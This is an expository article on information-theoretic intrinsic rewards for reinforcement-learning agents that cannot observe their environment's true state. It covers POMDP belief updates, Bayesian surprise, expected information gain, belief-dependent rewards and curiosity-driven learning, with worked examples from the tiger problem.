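# Information-theoretic rewards for agents that cannot see the true state of their environment

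## What can an agent be rewarded for when the state is hidden?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it a number, the reward, after each action. The agent gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers usually tie the reward to the state of the environment. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a point when the parcel is on the right shelf, but this works only if something can detect where the parcel is. Many agents get only camera images or noisy sensor readings, which partly reveal the true state. For these agents, designers often use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to base the reward on quantities the agent can calculate from its own predictions, such as how unexpected an observation was or how far it shifted the agent's beliefs. Such rewards are called intrinsic. Belikov (2026), in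 *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and on no hidden properties of the environment.

### Beliefs in place of states

The standard model of acting on incomplete evidence is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it with three sets and three functions. The sets are the environment's possible hidden states $S$, the actions $A$ and the observations $\Omega$. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability that the agent then observes $o$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.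 "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. If the agent could see $s$ at every step, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. When the agent can see the state, its policy can map states to actions. When the state is hidden, a policy that maps only the latest observation to an action does badly. A robot in an office building, for example, would make the same turn in every corridor that looked alike. The agent needs memory, which is usually condensed into a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the agent has computed its belief correctly, further details of its past actions and observations would add no information about the present state.

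Bayes' rule turns an old belief $b$ into a new one $b'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each possible state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how probable the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to one.

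### Two doors and a tiger

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, gives a small example in which an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a large prize behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. Listening does not move the tiger, and the agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise.

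The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. Suppose the first reading is "left". The transition step changes nothing, so the weights are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If the second reading is also "left", the weights become 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to about 0.97. A third "left" reading would raise it to about 0.995, but no number of readings would raise it to 1. If the second reading is "right" instead, both weights are 0.1275 and the belief returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of "left" readings and the number of "right" readings.

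In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, the agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for each listen. Opening a door on a belief of 0.5 therefore has an expected reward of −45, much worse than the −1 for listening. When the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the door on the other side. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent has to wait for a lead of five, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.96. The agent gets no reward for information itself. It listens because knowing more about where the tiger is helps it gain the reward and avoid the penalty behind the doors, and the same calculation covers actions that change the world and actions that only inform. Without that reward and penalty, the agent would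 have no reason to listen unless the designer supplied one.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Supplying that reason requires a way to measure uncertainty. Four main quantities are used for this, all measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

The surprisal of an observation $o$ is $-\log_2 p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability the agent's model gave it beforehand. An observation with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over a distribution, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits.

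The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same possibilities: $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum p \log_2 (p/q)$. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. If a belief changes from $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$ to $P = (0.9, 0.1)$, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one uncertain quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is defined as $I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$, where $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average entropy left in $Y$ once $Z$ is known. An accurate report of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit about the toss, while the toss of an independent coin carries none. A sound that identifies the outcome correctly 85% of the time carries an amount between the two.

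### Why the agent cannot score itself against the truth

Suppose the designer wants to give a reward of 1 whenever the tiger is behind the door the agent considers more likely, and 0 otherwise. After hearing "left" twice, the agent favours the left door, and the tiger is there in about 97 of every 100 such cases. The agent's record is identical in all 100: it listened, heard "left", listened again and heard "left" again. Any formula that takes only this record as input returns the same number each time, while the intended reward is 1 in some cases and 0 in others. Computing the intended reward therefore requires the state itself. In the original game, the agent opens a door and the environment returns a consequence that depends on where the tiger is. An agent whose only task is to find out where the tiger is may never open a door, and so may never get that feedback.

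The agent can compute the reward it should expect given its belief, $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. This reward is higher when the agent believes it is in a good state, but Cassandra and colleagues point out that the agent cannot choose its belief, because Bayes' rule and the observations determine it. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, this argument depends on the transition and observation functions in the agent's model being correct. The belief then gives the true probabilities of the states, and $\rho$ is the true expected reward. If the model is wrong or only partly learned, $\rho$ may differ from the true expected reward.

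Even with a perfect model, $\rho$ cannot reward knowledge as such. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a standard POMDP cannot penalise uncertainty itself, because the reward of a belief is an average of state rewards. For example, if listening has the same reward whichever door the tiger is behind, its average reward is the same for a belief of 0.5 as for one of 0.97. A reward for certainty has to depend on how concentrated the belief is, which no table of state rewards can express.

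Exploration adds a difficulty, because the designer often cares about the whole path rather than a single state. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that should cover every part of an unfamiliar terrain to find a wounded person who cannot move. The natural target is true-state entropy, which measures how evenly the robot's visits are spread over the actual positions. But the robot has only cameras and sensors and cannot access its true position, so it cannot count those visits.

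### Who else can see the state

Whether this forces the designer to use a substitute depends on who else can see the state, and when.

In a simulator, designers can compute a reward from the true state throughout training, even if the agent's policy receives only observations. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists exact link velocities, contact forces, object poses and terrain geometry among the variables that a simulator often exposes and a physical robot cannot measure directly. Roboticists call these variables privileged information and commonly use them in two ways. One gives the full state to the critic, which estimates future reward, while the actor, which picks the actions, gets only observations. The other first trains a teacher policy on the full state, then trains a student to reproduce the teacher's useful behaviour from observations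 alone. Either way, the final policy must run on the robot without privileged information.

Some agents learn the hidden state only after they have acted. A data centre, for example, has to assign a job to a server before anyone knows how long the job will run, but the length is on record once the job ends. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies this case, in which the learner acts on observations alone and receives the full list of hidden states after each training episode. Unlike the rescue robot, the paper's algorithm can therefore count the visits to every hidden state, and it adds an exploration bonus proportional to one over the square root of the count. The number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, observations and actions and the length of an episode. When the states are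 never revealed, some simple POMDPs require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length. Lee and colleagues find that seeing the state at once, as in a simulator, has no significant statistical advantage over seeing it afterwards, because the final policy must work from observations in both cases.

In the third case, nobody sees the state, during training or later. This is the standard POMDP, and the rescue robot faces it when no simulator of the terrain exists. Designers use information-theoretic rewards in all three cases, but here they have no alternative. They need a proxy reward, which is based on something they can measure instead of the target they can't, and they cannot directly check how well the two agree.

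### Three things an agent may not know

So far, "uncertainty" has meant uncertainty about where the tiger is. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, name three things an agent may be uncertain about: its current state, the dynamics of the environment, and the outcomes of its actions. In the tiger problem, the current state is the tiger's position. The dynamics are the fixed rules, such as listening being right 85 times in 100, which a less informed agent would have to learn. The outcome of listening is whether the next reading is right or wrong, which is pure chance.

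*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first two kinds of uncertainty with a cup of tea. "Is there milk in my tea?" is a question about the hidden state, and "What does milky tea taste like?" is a question about the rules. The paper illustrates the third kind with a gamble. A player can learn the odds by playing, but even a player who is certain that the chance of winning is 50% cannot tell whether the next round will win. More data removes the first two kinds, called reducible or epistemic uncertainty, if the observations carry information about them. The third kind, called irreducible or aleatoric uncertainty, remains however long the agent plays.

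The first two kinds can lead to different behaviour. According to Schwartenbeck and colleagues, an agent trying to identify the hidden state looks for observations with a clear meaning, as a bird does when it flies to a vantage point before hunting. An agent trying to learn the rules chooses options whose results it cannot yet predict. A designer who rewards "reducing uncertainty" therefore has to decide which kind of uncertainty the agent should reduce.

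A single belief can cover both the current state and the unknown rules of the environment. Katt and colleagues build on a model that treats the rules as part of the hidden state. Alongside the ordinary state, the agent tracks counts of how often each combination of state and action led to each next state and observation, and it estimates the probabilities from these counts. Since the agent never sees the states, it is also uncertain about the counts, so its belief covers states and counts together.

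In the two-door example, an agent can learn how reliable its ear is without ever finding out where the tiger was. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to a good ear, right with probability 0.85, and a useless one, right with probability 0.5. The first reading doesn't change these credences, because "left" is equally likely with either ear. The second reading does, because two readings match with probability 0.745 if the ear is good and 0.5 if it is useless. Two matching readings therefore raise the credence in the good ear from 0.5 to about 0.60, and two conflicting readings lower it to about 0.34. Doubt about the ear also makes the agent less sure where the tiger is. After two readings of "left", this agent assigns a probability of about 0.78 to the tiger being behind the left door, while an agent certain that its ear is good would assign 0.97.

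Chance can also create new uncertainty that the agent can reduce. When the agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door and the agent's belief returns to 0.5. The agent could not have predicted the new position from anything it had learned, but it can find the tiger again by listening.

### What stands in for the truth

When the state is hidden, an agent can be rewarded for surprise, change in belief, or variety of observations. A surprise reward is the surprisal of each observation, since a badly predicted event suggests that the agent has something left to learn. But pure randomness is also badly predicted and can hold the agent's attention forever, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. A belief-change reward is the KL divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its belief before it, so an observation counts only to the extent that it changes the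 belief. A variety reward is the entropy of everything the agent has observed, in the hope that varied observations come from varied hidden states.

The second family is the oldest and comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, drew on Shannon's work to measure how much an experimenter learns from an experiment, given their prior beliefs. Lindley's stated aim was to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives the resulting criterion, now called expected information gain, in three equivalent forms: the expected KL divergence from the old belief to the new one, the expected fall in entropy, and the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data.

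The criterion can also be interpreted as the expected improvement in a forecaster's score. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the true answer. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) recounts that the expected improvement in this score from seeing the data is exactly the information gain. Scoring any single forecast requires the true answer, but calculating the expected improvement requires only a model. This explains much of the criterion's appeal when the state is hidden, but it also means that the accuracy of the calculation depends entirely on the model.

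Lindley's experimenter already had a statistical model when choosing experiments. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, applied a related idea to agents that act step by step and have to learn their world model, the predictor of what follows their actions, as they go. Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve that predictor. An earlier design of Schmidhuber's had rewarded the agent for every mismatch between prediction and reality, but in a partly random environment such an agent fixates on whatever is inherently unpredictable. The 1991 system instead rewarded improvement in the reliability of the predictions, which later work calls learning progress. In a test in an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, the model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random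 search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) cites Lindley and Schmidhuber together for the principle that an agent should collect the data that most improve its model of the environment.

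## How is a change of belief turned into a reward?

A belief-change reward compares two beliefs about the same unknown. Write $\theta$ for the unknown, which could be the tiger's position or the reliability of the agent's ear. Write $b(\theta)$ for the agent's belief before an observation $o$, and $b'(\theta)$ for the belief that Bayes' rule gives afterwards. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one:

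$$D(b'\,\|\,b) = \sum_\theta b'(\theta)\,\log_2 \frac{b'(\theta)}{b(\theta)}$$

Bayes' rule makes the ratio $b'(\theta)/b(\theta)$ equal to $p(o\mid\theta)/p(o)$. A hypothesis therefore gains credence if it gave the observation a higher probability than the agent's overall forecast did, and loses credence if it gave a lower one. If every hypothesis gave the observation the same probability, the ratio is 1 for all of them and the reward is zero, however improbable the observation was. For example, a screen of random static has very high surprisal but no Bayesian surprise for an agent that already knows it is looking at static.

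### The average over possible observations

An agent choosing an action has not yet seen the observation, so it needs the average of this reward over everything it might observe. Its model gives each observation the probability $p(o) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta)$. Write $b'_o$ for the belief that would follow observation $o$. Since $p(o)\,b'_o(\theta) = b(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta)$, the average is

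$$\sum_o p(o)\,D(b'_o\,\|\,b) = \sum_{o,\theta} b(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta)\,\log_2\frac{p(o\mid\theta)}{p(o)} = H(O) - H(O\mid\theta)$$

This is the mutual information between the observation and the unknown.

The same average can be written in terms of beliefs. Splitting the logarithm of $b'_o(\theta)/b(\theta)$ into two terms gives

$$\sum_o p(o)\,D(b'_o\,\|\,b) = H(b) - \sum_o p(o)\,H(b'_o)$$

which is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. The step relies on the fact that the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the old belief. An agent that expected its next observation to move its belief to the left, on average, should have moved it already. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, use this fact to show that expected gains accumulate over a sequence of actions.

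Both derivations weight the observations by $p(o)$, which comes from the agent's model. The three quantities are therefore equal in practice only if the model is correct about how often each observation occurs. The model also limits what the agent can learn. Sun and colleagues point out that if the model's predictions depend only on the sign of $\theta$, the agent can learn nothing else about $\theta$.

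### What two readings are worth

In the two-door problem, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The first reading raises the belief for one door to 0.85 and leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty. The agent gains 0.390 bits whichever reading it hears, and the KL divergence is also 0.390 bits.

Suppose the first reading was "left". The value of the second now depends on what the agent hears:

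| Second reading | Probability | New belief in "left" | KL divergence (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.745 | 0.970 | 0.115 | 0.414 |
| "right" | 0.255 | 0.500 | 0.486 | −0.390 |
| Average | | 0.850 | 0.209 | 0.209 |

The average new belief is 0.85, the same as the old one. The two rewards also have the same average, 0.209 bits, as the derivation requires. Calculating from observations gives the same average: the agent's forecast for the second reading has an entropy of 0.819 bits, which would fall to 0.610 bits if the agent knew where the tiger was, a difference of 0.209 bits.

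### Choosing between divergence and entropy reduction

Although the averages agree, the two rewards rank the readings in opposite orders. With KL divergence, the reward for a contradicting reading is more than four times the reward for a confirming one. With entropy reduction, the reward for the contradicting reading is −0.390 bits, because the agent is less certain than before.

If the unknown is fixed and the model is correct, the choice between the two rewards doesn't affect which policy is best. At every step, both rewards have the same expected value given the current belief, so any policy has the same expected total under both. The agent can't gain from contradictions because it can't make them more frequent.

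The totals from an actual run can still differ. After hearing "left" and then "right", the agent has collected 0.876 bits of divergence, yet its belief is back at 0.5 and it knows no more than it did at the start. Sun and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation where a learner estimates the probabilities of three outcomes from 1,000 samples. The sum of the one-step divergences climbs steadily, while the divergence of the current belief from the initial one goes up and down, and the gap between them becomes large. They conclude that these gains can be added up like ordinary rewards only when the agent is planning ahead and averaging over what it might see, not when it has already collected them.

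Entropy reductions do add up along every run, because the intermediate values cancel and leave the starting entropy minus the final entropy. But they penalise useful corrections. If an agent has heard "left" twice when the tiger is on the right, two readings of "right" would raise its belief in the correct door from 0.03 to 0.5, but it would lose 0.805 bits of reward.

The choice between divergence and entropy reduction matters more when the agent's model is wrong. If the sounds carried no information about the tiger but the agent still assumed they were 85% accurate, the second reading would earn an average reward of 0.300 bits under divergence and 0.012 bits under entropy reduction.

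If the unknown can change, the designer must also choose which earlier belief to compare the new one with. Opening a door resets the game, so a belief of 0.97 drops to 0.5. The divergence from the belief held before the action is 1.55 bits, although the agent has learned nothing about where the tiger is now. Belikov instead compares the belief after the observation with the one the model predicted just before it, so opening the door earns no reward for information about the tiger's new position.

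In *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, Shih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a game in which two fleets of spaceships compete on a partly visible map. The game randomises some hidden rules once and keeps them fixed for five matches. The agent's intrinsic reward is the realised fall in entropy of two beliefs, one about the hidden rules and one about which map tiles score points. The weights on this reward shrink linearly from the first match to the last, because knowledge gained early can be used in every later match.

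A designer can also avoid the choice by rewarding the expected gain. The agent then receives 0.209 bits for the second reading whatever it hears, so luck in that reading doesn't affect the reward, but the reward depends entirely on the model's forecast.

### Why the reward runs out

Let $b_0$ be the agent's initial belief about a fixed unknown and $b_t$ its belief after $t$ observations. The expected gain from observation $t$ is the expected value of $H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)$. When these are added together, every entropy except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

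$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)\big] = H(b_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_n)\big] \le H(b_0)$$

The inequality holds because the entropy of a distribution over finitely many possibilities is never negative. So the agent can't expect to gain more information in total than it originally lacked, whatever actions it takes. Each expected gain is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative either. The reward fades because the expected gains must shrink towards zero if none is negative and their sum can't exceed a fixed limit.

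The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the tiger's position. Averaged over all possible runs, the first two readings remove 0.599 bits of this uncertainty, and a third removes a further 0.137 bits. Within a single run, the expected gain from each reading need not fall steadily. After two conflicting readings, the agent's belief is back at 0.5, and the next reading is again expected to remove 0.390 bits.

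A reward of zero means that the agent expects to learn nothing more from the observations it can get, though it may still not know the answer. An agent that knew listening told it nothing about where the tiger was would have an expected gain of zero from its first reading onwards, and would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the tiger's location.

There is no such ceiling when the unknown is continuous. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The expected total gain from $T$ flips grows in proportion to $\log T$, without limit. Each extra flip still adds less than the one before. Going from 1,000 flips to 2,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 200. The proof of the ceiling fails here because the continuous version of entropy can be negative, and it falls to minus infinity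 as a belief concentrates on a single point.

The reward also does not fade if the unknown keeps changing. Belikov points out that each throw of a fair die gives an observer $\ln 6$ nats (about 2.58 bits) of information about how it landed. An agent rewarded for locating the tiger could likewise keep listening and then opening a door to reset the game. The bound applies to each new position separately, so the total over many resets has no limit.

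### When the agent is learning the rules

The rules of a physical environment are usually fixed and continuous, so the finite bound does not settle whether the reward for learning them fades. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) study this case, assuming that the agent sees the state and that the next state is an unknown function of the present state and action plus Gaussian noise of constant strength. They argue that the information gained from one more transition converges to zero as the number of observed transitions grows. The value of any policy, calculated with this information gain as a bonus, then converges to its value on the original task alone. A reward based on prediction error may never fade, because noise can keep the error high.

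The result needs two further assumptions. The agent's prior must give some probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. The data must also allow statistical tests to distinguish the truth from more distant alternatives, with error rates that fall exponentially as data accumulates. A classical theorem by Schwartz then implies that the agent's belief concentrates on the true rules.

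The last step of the proof is less rigorous than the rest. It treats the final belief as a single point and subtracts that point's entropy from itself to get zero. For continuous parameters, both entropies are minus infinity, so the subtraction is undefined. The conclusion holds in simple cases such as the coin, where the gain per flip shrinks to zero, but the general claim needs a more careful argument.

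Caron and colleagues also show how fast the gain shrinks. If the state and action together have $d$ dimensions and the unknown function has smoothness $\alpha$, then with a suitable prior the gain shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$ after $n$ transitions. With $\alpha = 2$, halving the reward takes 8 times as much data in 2 dimensions and 128 times as much in 10. This rate is for data that arrive passively. A curious agent chooses its own data, which can speed up learning in some problems. The theorem also doesn't cover hidden states, where an agent has to learn the rules without ever seeing the states they govern.

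The experiments agree with the theory. In one, a car with random noise added to its motion has to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. As the world model received more data from random driving, the estimated information gain fell towards zero, while prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off well above zero. When the noise varied with position and speed, an agent that used its world model to plan for information gain reached the goal in 18 of 20 runs, in under 1,000 steps each. The same planner, rewarded instead for the entropy of its predictions, succeeded in 8 of 20.

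### Planning for knowledge

In that experiment, when the noise was constant, an agent that received the same information-gain bonus only after each transition, without planning ahead, did no better than one acting at random. An agent often has to take several uninformative steps before it can learn anything, as when a robot has to cross an empty corridor to reach an unexplored room.

Sun and colleagues write the value of an action as its immediate expected gain plus the expected value of the best continuation. Here $h$ is the history so far, $g(a)$ is the expected gain from action $a$, and $h'$ is the history extended by $a$ and the resulting observation:

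$$q(h,a) = g(a) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a'} q(h',a')\Big]$$

For a fixed number of remaining steps, choosing the action with the highest $q$ maximises the expected total gain. Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the computation needed to find $q$ exactly by the number of actions times the number of observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so looking ten steps ahead means considering about 60 million sequences.

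Standard POMDP solvers avoid much of this computation because, with ordinary rewards, the value of following a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief. It is the average of what the plan would yield from each state, weighted by the belief. The agent can pick the best plan for its current belief, so the optimal value is the maximum of several linear functions, which is a convex function made of linear pieces. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) recounts Sondik's proof that the value function keeps this shape at every step of the calculation. A solver therefore needs to store only a finite list of linear functions.

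Entropy is not linear in the belief, so it does not fit this scheme. Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, introduced the ρPOMDP, in which the reward $\rho$ can be any function of the belief. They proved that if $\rho$ is convex, the value function is convex too. Straight lines can then approximate $\rho$ as closely as the designer likes, so existing solvers need only limited changes.

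A convex reward also gives an agent no reason to turn down free information. The possible new beliefs average out to the old one, so a convex reward is on average at least as high after an observation as before it.

The most common convex choice is negative entropy, $-H(b)$, which is highest when the agent is certain. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) approximates it with tangent lines and bounds the resulting error. In the tiger problem, suppose the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. The tangent at that belief gives a reward of −0.234 if the tiger is on the left and −2.737 if it is on the right. When the probability rises to 0.97, the expected reward from the same tangent is −0.310, while the true negative entropy is −0.194. Adding a tangent closer to 0.97 would reduce this error.

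Expected information gain itself has the opposite shape. Listening is worth 0.390 bits at a belief of 0.5 and nothing at certainty, so the curve bends downwards. Fortunately, the designer can convert one reward into the other. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number just below 1 by which planners shrink each later reward, and $H_t$ is the entropy of the belief at step $t$, then over an endless run

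$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(H_t - H_{t+1}) = H_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t H_{t+1}$$

Because the starting entropy $H_0$ is the same for every policy, rewarding each fall in entropy leads to the same best policy as penalising the remaining entropy at each step. The penalty is also convex, as the solvers require.

Some goals cannot be expressed as convex rewards. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) considers two examples: an agent that must gather information while preserving privacy, and a reward that the agent gets only when its belief in the most likely location passes a threshold. Its planner samples possible futures in a search tree, which puts no restriction on the reward's shape. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) extends tree search to continuous problems by representing the belief as a set of weighted samples. Other work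 replaces convexity with a limit on how steeply the reward may change with the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) shows that if the reward has such a limit, so does the value function. The total absolute difference between the belief and a uniform one meets this condition, but entropy does not, because its slope becomes infinite as the belief approaches certainty.

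Belief-dependent rewards can also be based on an agent's beliefs about the rules of its environment. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues use them in *Active Learning of MDP Models* to train an agent to learn an environment's transition probabilities when no task is specified.

### Rewarding correct guesses

Spaan, Veiga and Lima (2015), in *Decision-theoretic planning under uncertainty with information rewards for active cooperative perception*, instead stay within the standard POMDP. They give the agent extra actions that let it commit to a guess about some feature of the state. A correct guess earns a reward, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and the agent can also decline to guess.

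The sizes of the reward and the penalty determine how sure the agent has to be before it guesses. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns −9 and declining earns 0. Guessing is worthwhile only when the agent's belief is above 0.9. After one "left", a guess has an expected reward of 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.5, so the agent should decline. After two, the expected reward is about 0.70, so an agent with no other goal has a reason to listen a second time.

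Guesses avoid the limits of ordinary state rewards because the agent can choose among them. The expected reward of each guess is linear in the agent's belief, but the expected reward of the best guess is convex, as is the maximum of the tangents. The tangent at 0.85 equals the expected score of an agent that commits to the forecast "85% left" and receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. With enough guesses and suitable scores, the designer can therefore approximate negative entropy as closely as with tangents.

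An agent can plan with these rewards without seeing the true state, because planning requires only their expected values, which it can compute from its belief. But an agent that learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives needs a simulator or a later record to score its guesses.

### Finding a gas leak

*Dynamic Correction of Erroneous State Estimates via Diffusion Bayesian Exploration* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies an information-gain reward to a simulated robot searching for the source of a hazardous gas. Seven quantities are unknown: the source's two coordinates, the strength of the release, the wind's speed and direction, how quickly the gas spreads and how long it lasts. The robot carries a cheap sensor that sometimes misses the gas.

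A particle filter represents the belief as a large set of weighted guesses about all seven quantities. After each sensor reading, the filter updates the weights by Bayes' rule. As long as the guesses themselves don't change, the Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the new weights and the old. The robot's reward for a move is the expected value of this divergence at the next reading, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the discounted total reward. Shi and colleagues trained the robots on 1,000 simulated leaks and tested them on 500 others.

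When the initial guesses covered the area where the source could be, their system completed 90% of its missions in the smaller of two environments. An earlier method, which also combines reinforcement learning with rewards for belief updates, did equally well. Infotaxis, which plans each move to gain as much information as possible, completed 85%. In the larger environment, the two learned methods completed 90% and 87%, but infotaxis completed fewer than 5%.

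The results changed when the initial guesses were in the wrong place. In the smaller environment, the earlier method completed 45% of its missions when the guesses only partly overlapped the true source area, and fewer than 5% when they missed it entirely. Reweighting cannot fix this, because a location with no guesses has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the later readings are. The new system adds some guesses outside the current range, moves existing ones at random and checks whether the data support the moves. It still completed 89% of its missions when the initial guesses missed the source area.

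## Should an agent seek surprise or avoid it?

An agent rewarded for changing its belief has to keep a belief over hypotheses and update it, which takes a lot of computation when the world model is a large neural network. Computing surprisal takes less, because it requires only the probability that the model had assigned to what the agent then observed. Designers have either rewarded surprisal, so that the agent looks for events it cannot predict, or penalized it, so that the agent looks for situations in which nothing unexpected happens.

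### What surprisal consists of

Bayes' rule gives $p(o) = p(o\mid\theta)\,b(\theta)/b'(\theta)$ for every hypothesis $\theta$ that the observation does not rule out. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over the new belief splits the surprisal of a single observation in two:

$$-\log_2 p(o) = D(b'\,\|\,b) + \sum_\theta b'(\theta)\,\big[-\log_2 p(o\mid\theta)\big]$$

The divergence is the Bayesian surprise. The sum is the surprisal that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In the two-door problem, hearing "right" after "left" has a surprisal of 1.97 bits, of which only 0.49 bits are Bayesian surprise.

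Averaging over everything the agent might observe gives

$$H(O) = I(O;\theta) + H(O\mid\theta)$$

so expected surprisal equals information gain plus irreducible noise. The first reading in the two-door problem has an expected surprisal of 1 bit, made up of 0.39 bits of information about the tiger and 0.61 bits of noise from the agent's unreliable hearing. For the second reading, the information falls to 0.21 bits and the noise stays at 0.61. An agent that earns surprisal can go on listening for ever and collect at least 0.61 bits per reading, long after it has found the tiger.

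The room could also have a display that shows the result of a new fair coin toss at every step. The agent knows the coin is fair, so it learns nothing from the display, yet each toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. The first reading offers the same expected reward as a toss. The second reading has an expected surprisal of only 0.82 bits, so the agent gets more reward by watching the coin.

*Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposed correction that subtracts the surprisal of the most probable outcome from that of the observed outcome. This brings the score of every throw at the dartboard to zero, but only because every spot is equally likely to be hit. If the agent already knew where the tiger was, a misleading sound would still score 2.5 bits after the correction.

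Surprisal has one advantage over Bayesian surprise. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent already has a lot of data, one more observation hardly changes its belief. Their example is the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. A single sighting would barely have changed a well-informed belief about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small, even though the discovery was very important.

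The decomposition also assumes that the agent's forecasts are correct. If they are wrong, the average surprisal exceeds the true entropy by the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth. Learning usually removes this excess, but it can persist forever if the model is too simple. For example, suppose a display alternates strictly between black and white, but the model treats each frame as independent of the last. The model settles on a probability of one half for each colour, so the agent earns 1 bit per frame even though the display is perfectly predictable.

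### Where prediction error works

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on surprise alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. One neural network condensed each screen into a list of features, and another predicted the next features from the current ones and the agent's action. The reward was the squared error of this prediction, which is equivalent to surprisal if the prediction is treated as the center of a bell curve of fixed width.

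The agents learned to play many of the games. With the best features, they scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., they discovered 11 levels. In two-player Pong, when both players were curious agents, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

The decomposition helps explain this success. These games contain little randomness, so the noise term is close to zero and nearly all the surprisal comes from rules and places the agent has yet to learn. The reward therefore fades for familiar events and stays high for new ones. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and the game harder to predict. Losing returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times, so it learns to stay alive.

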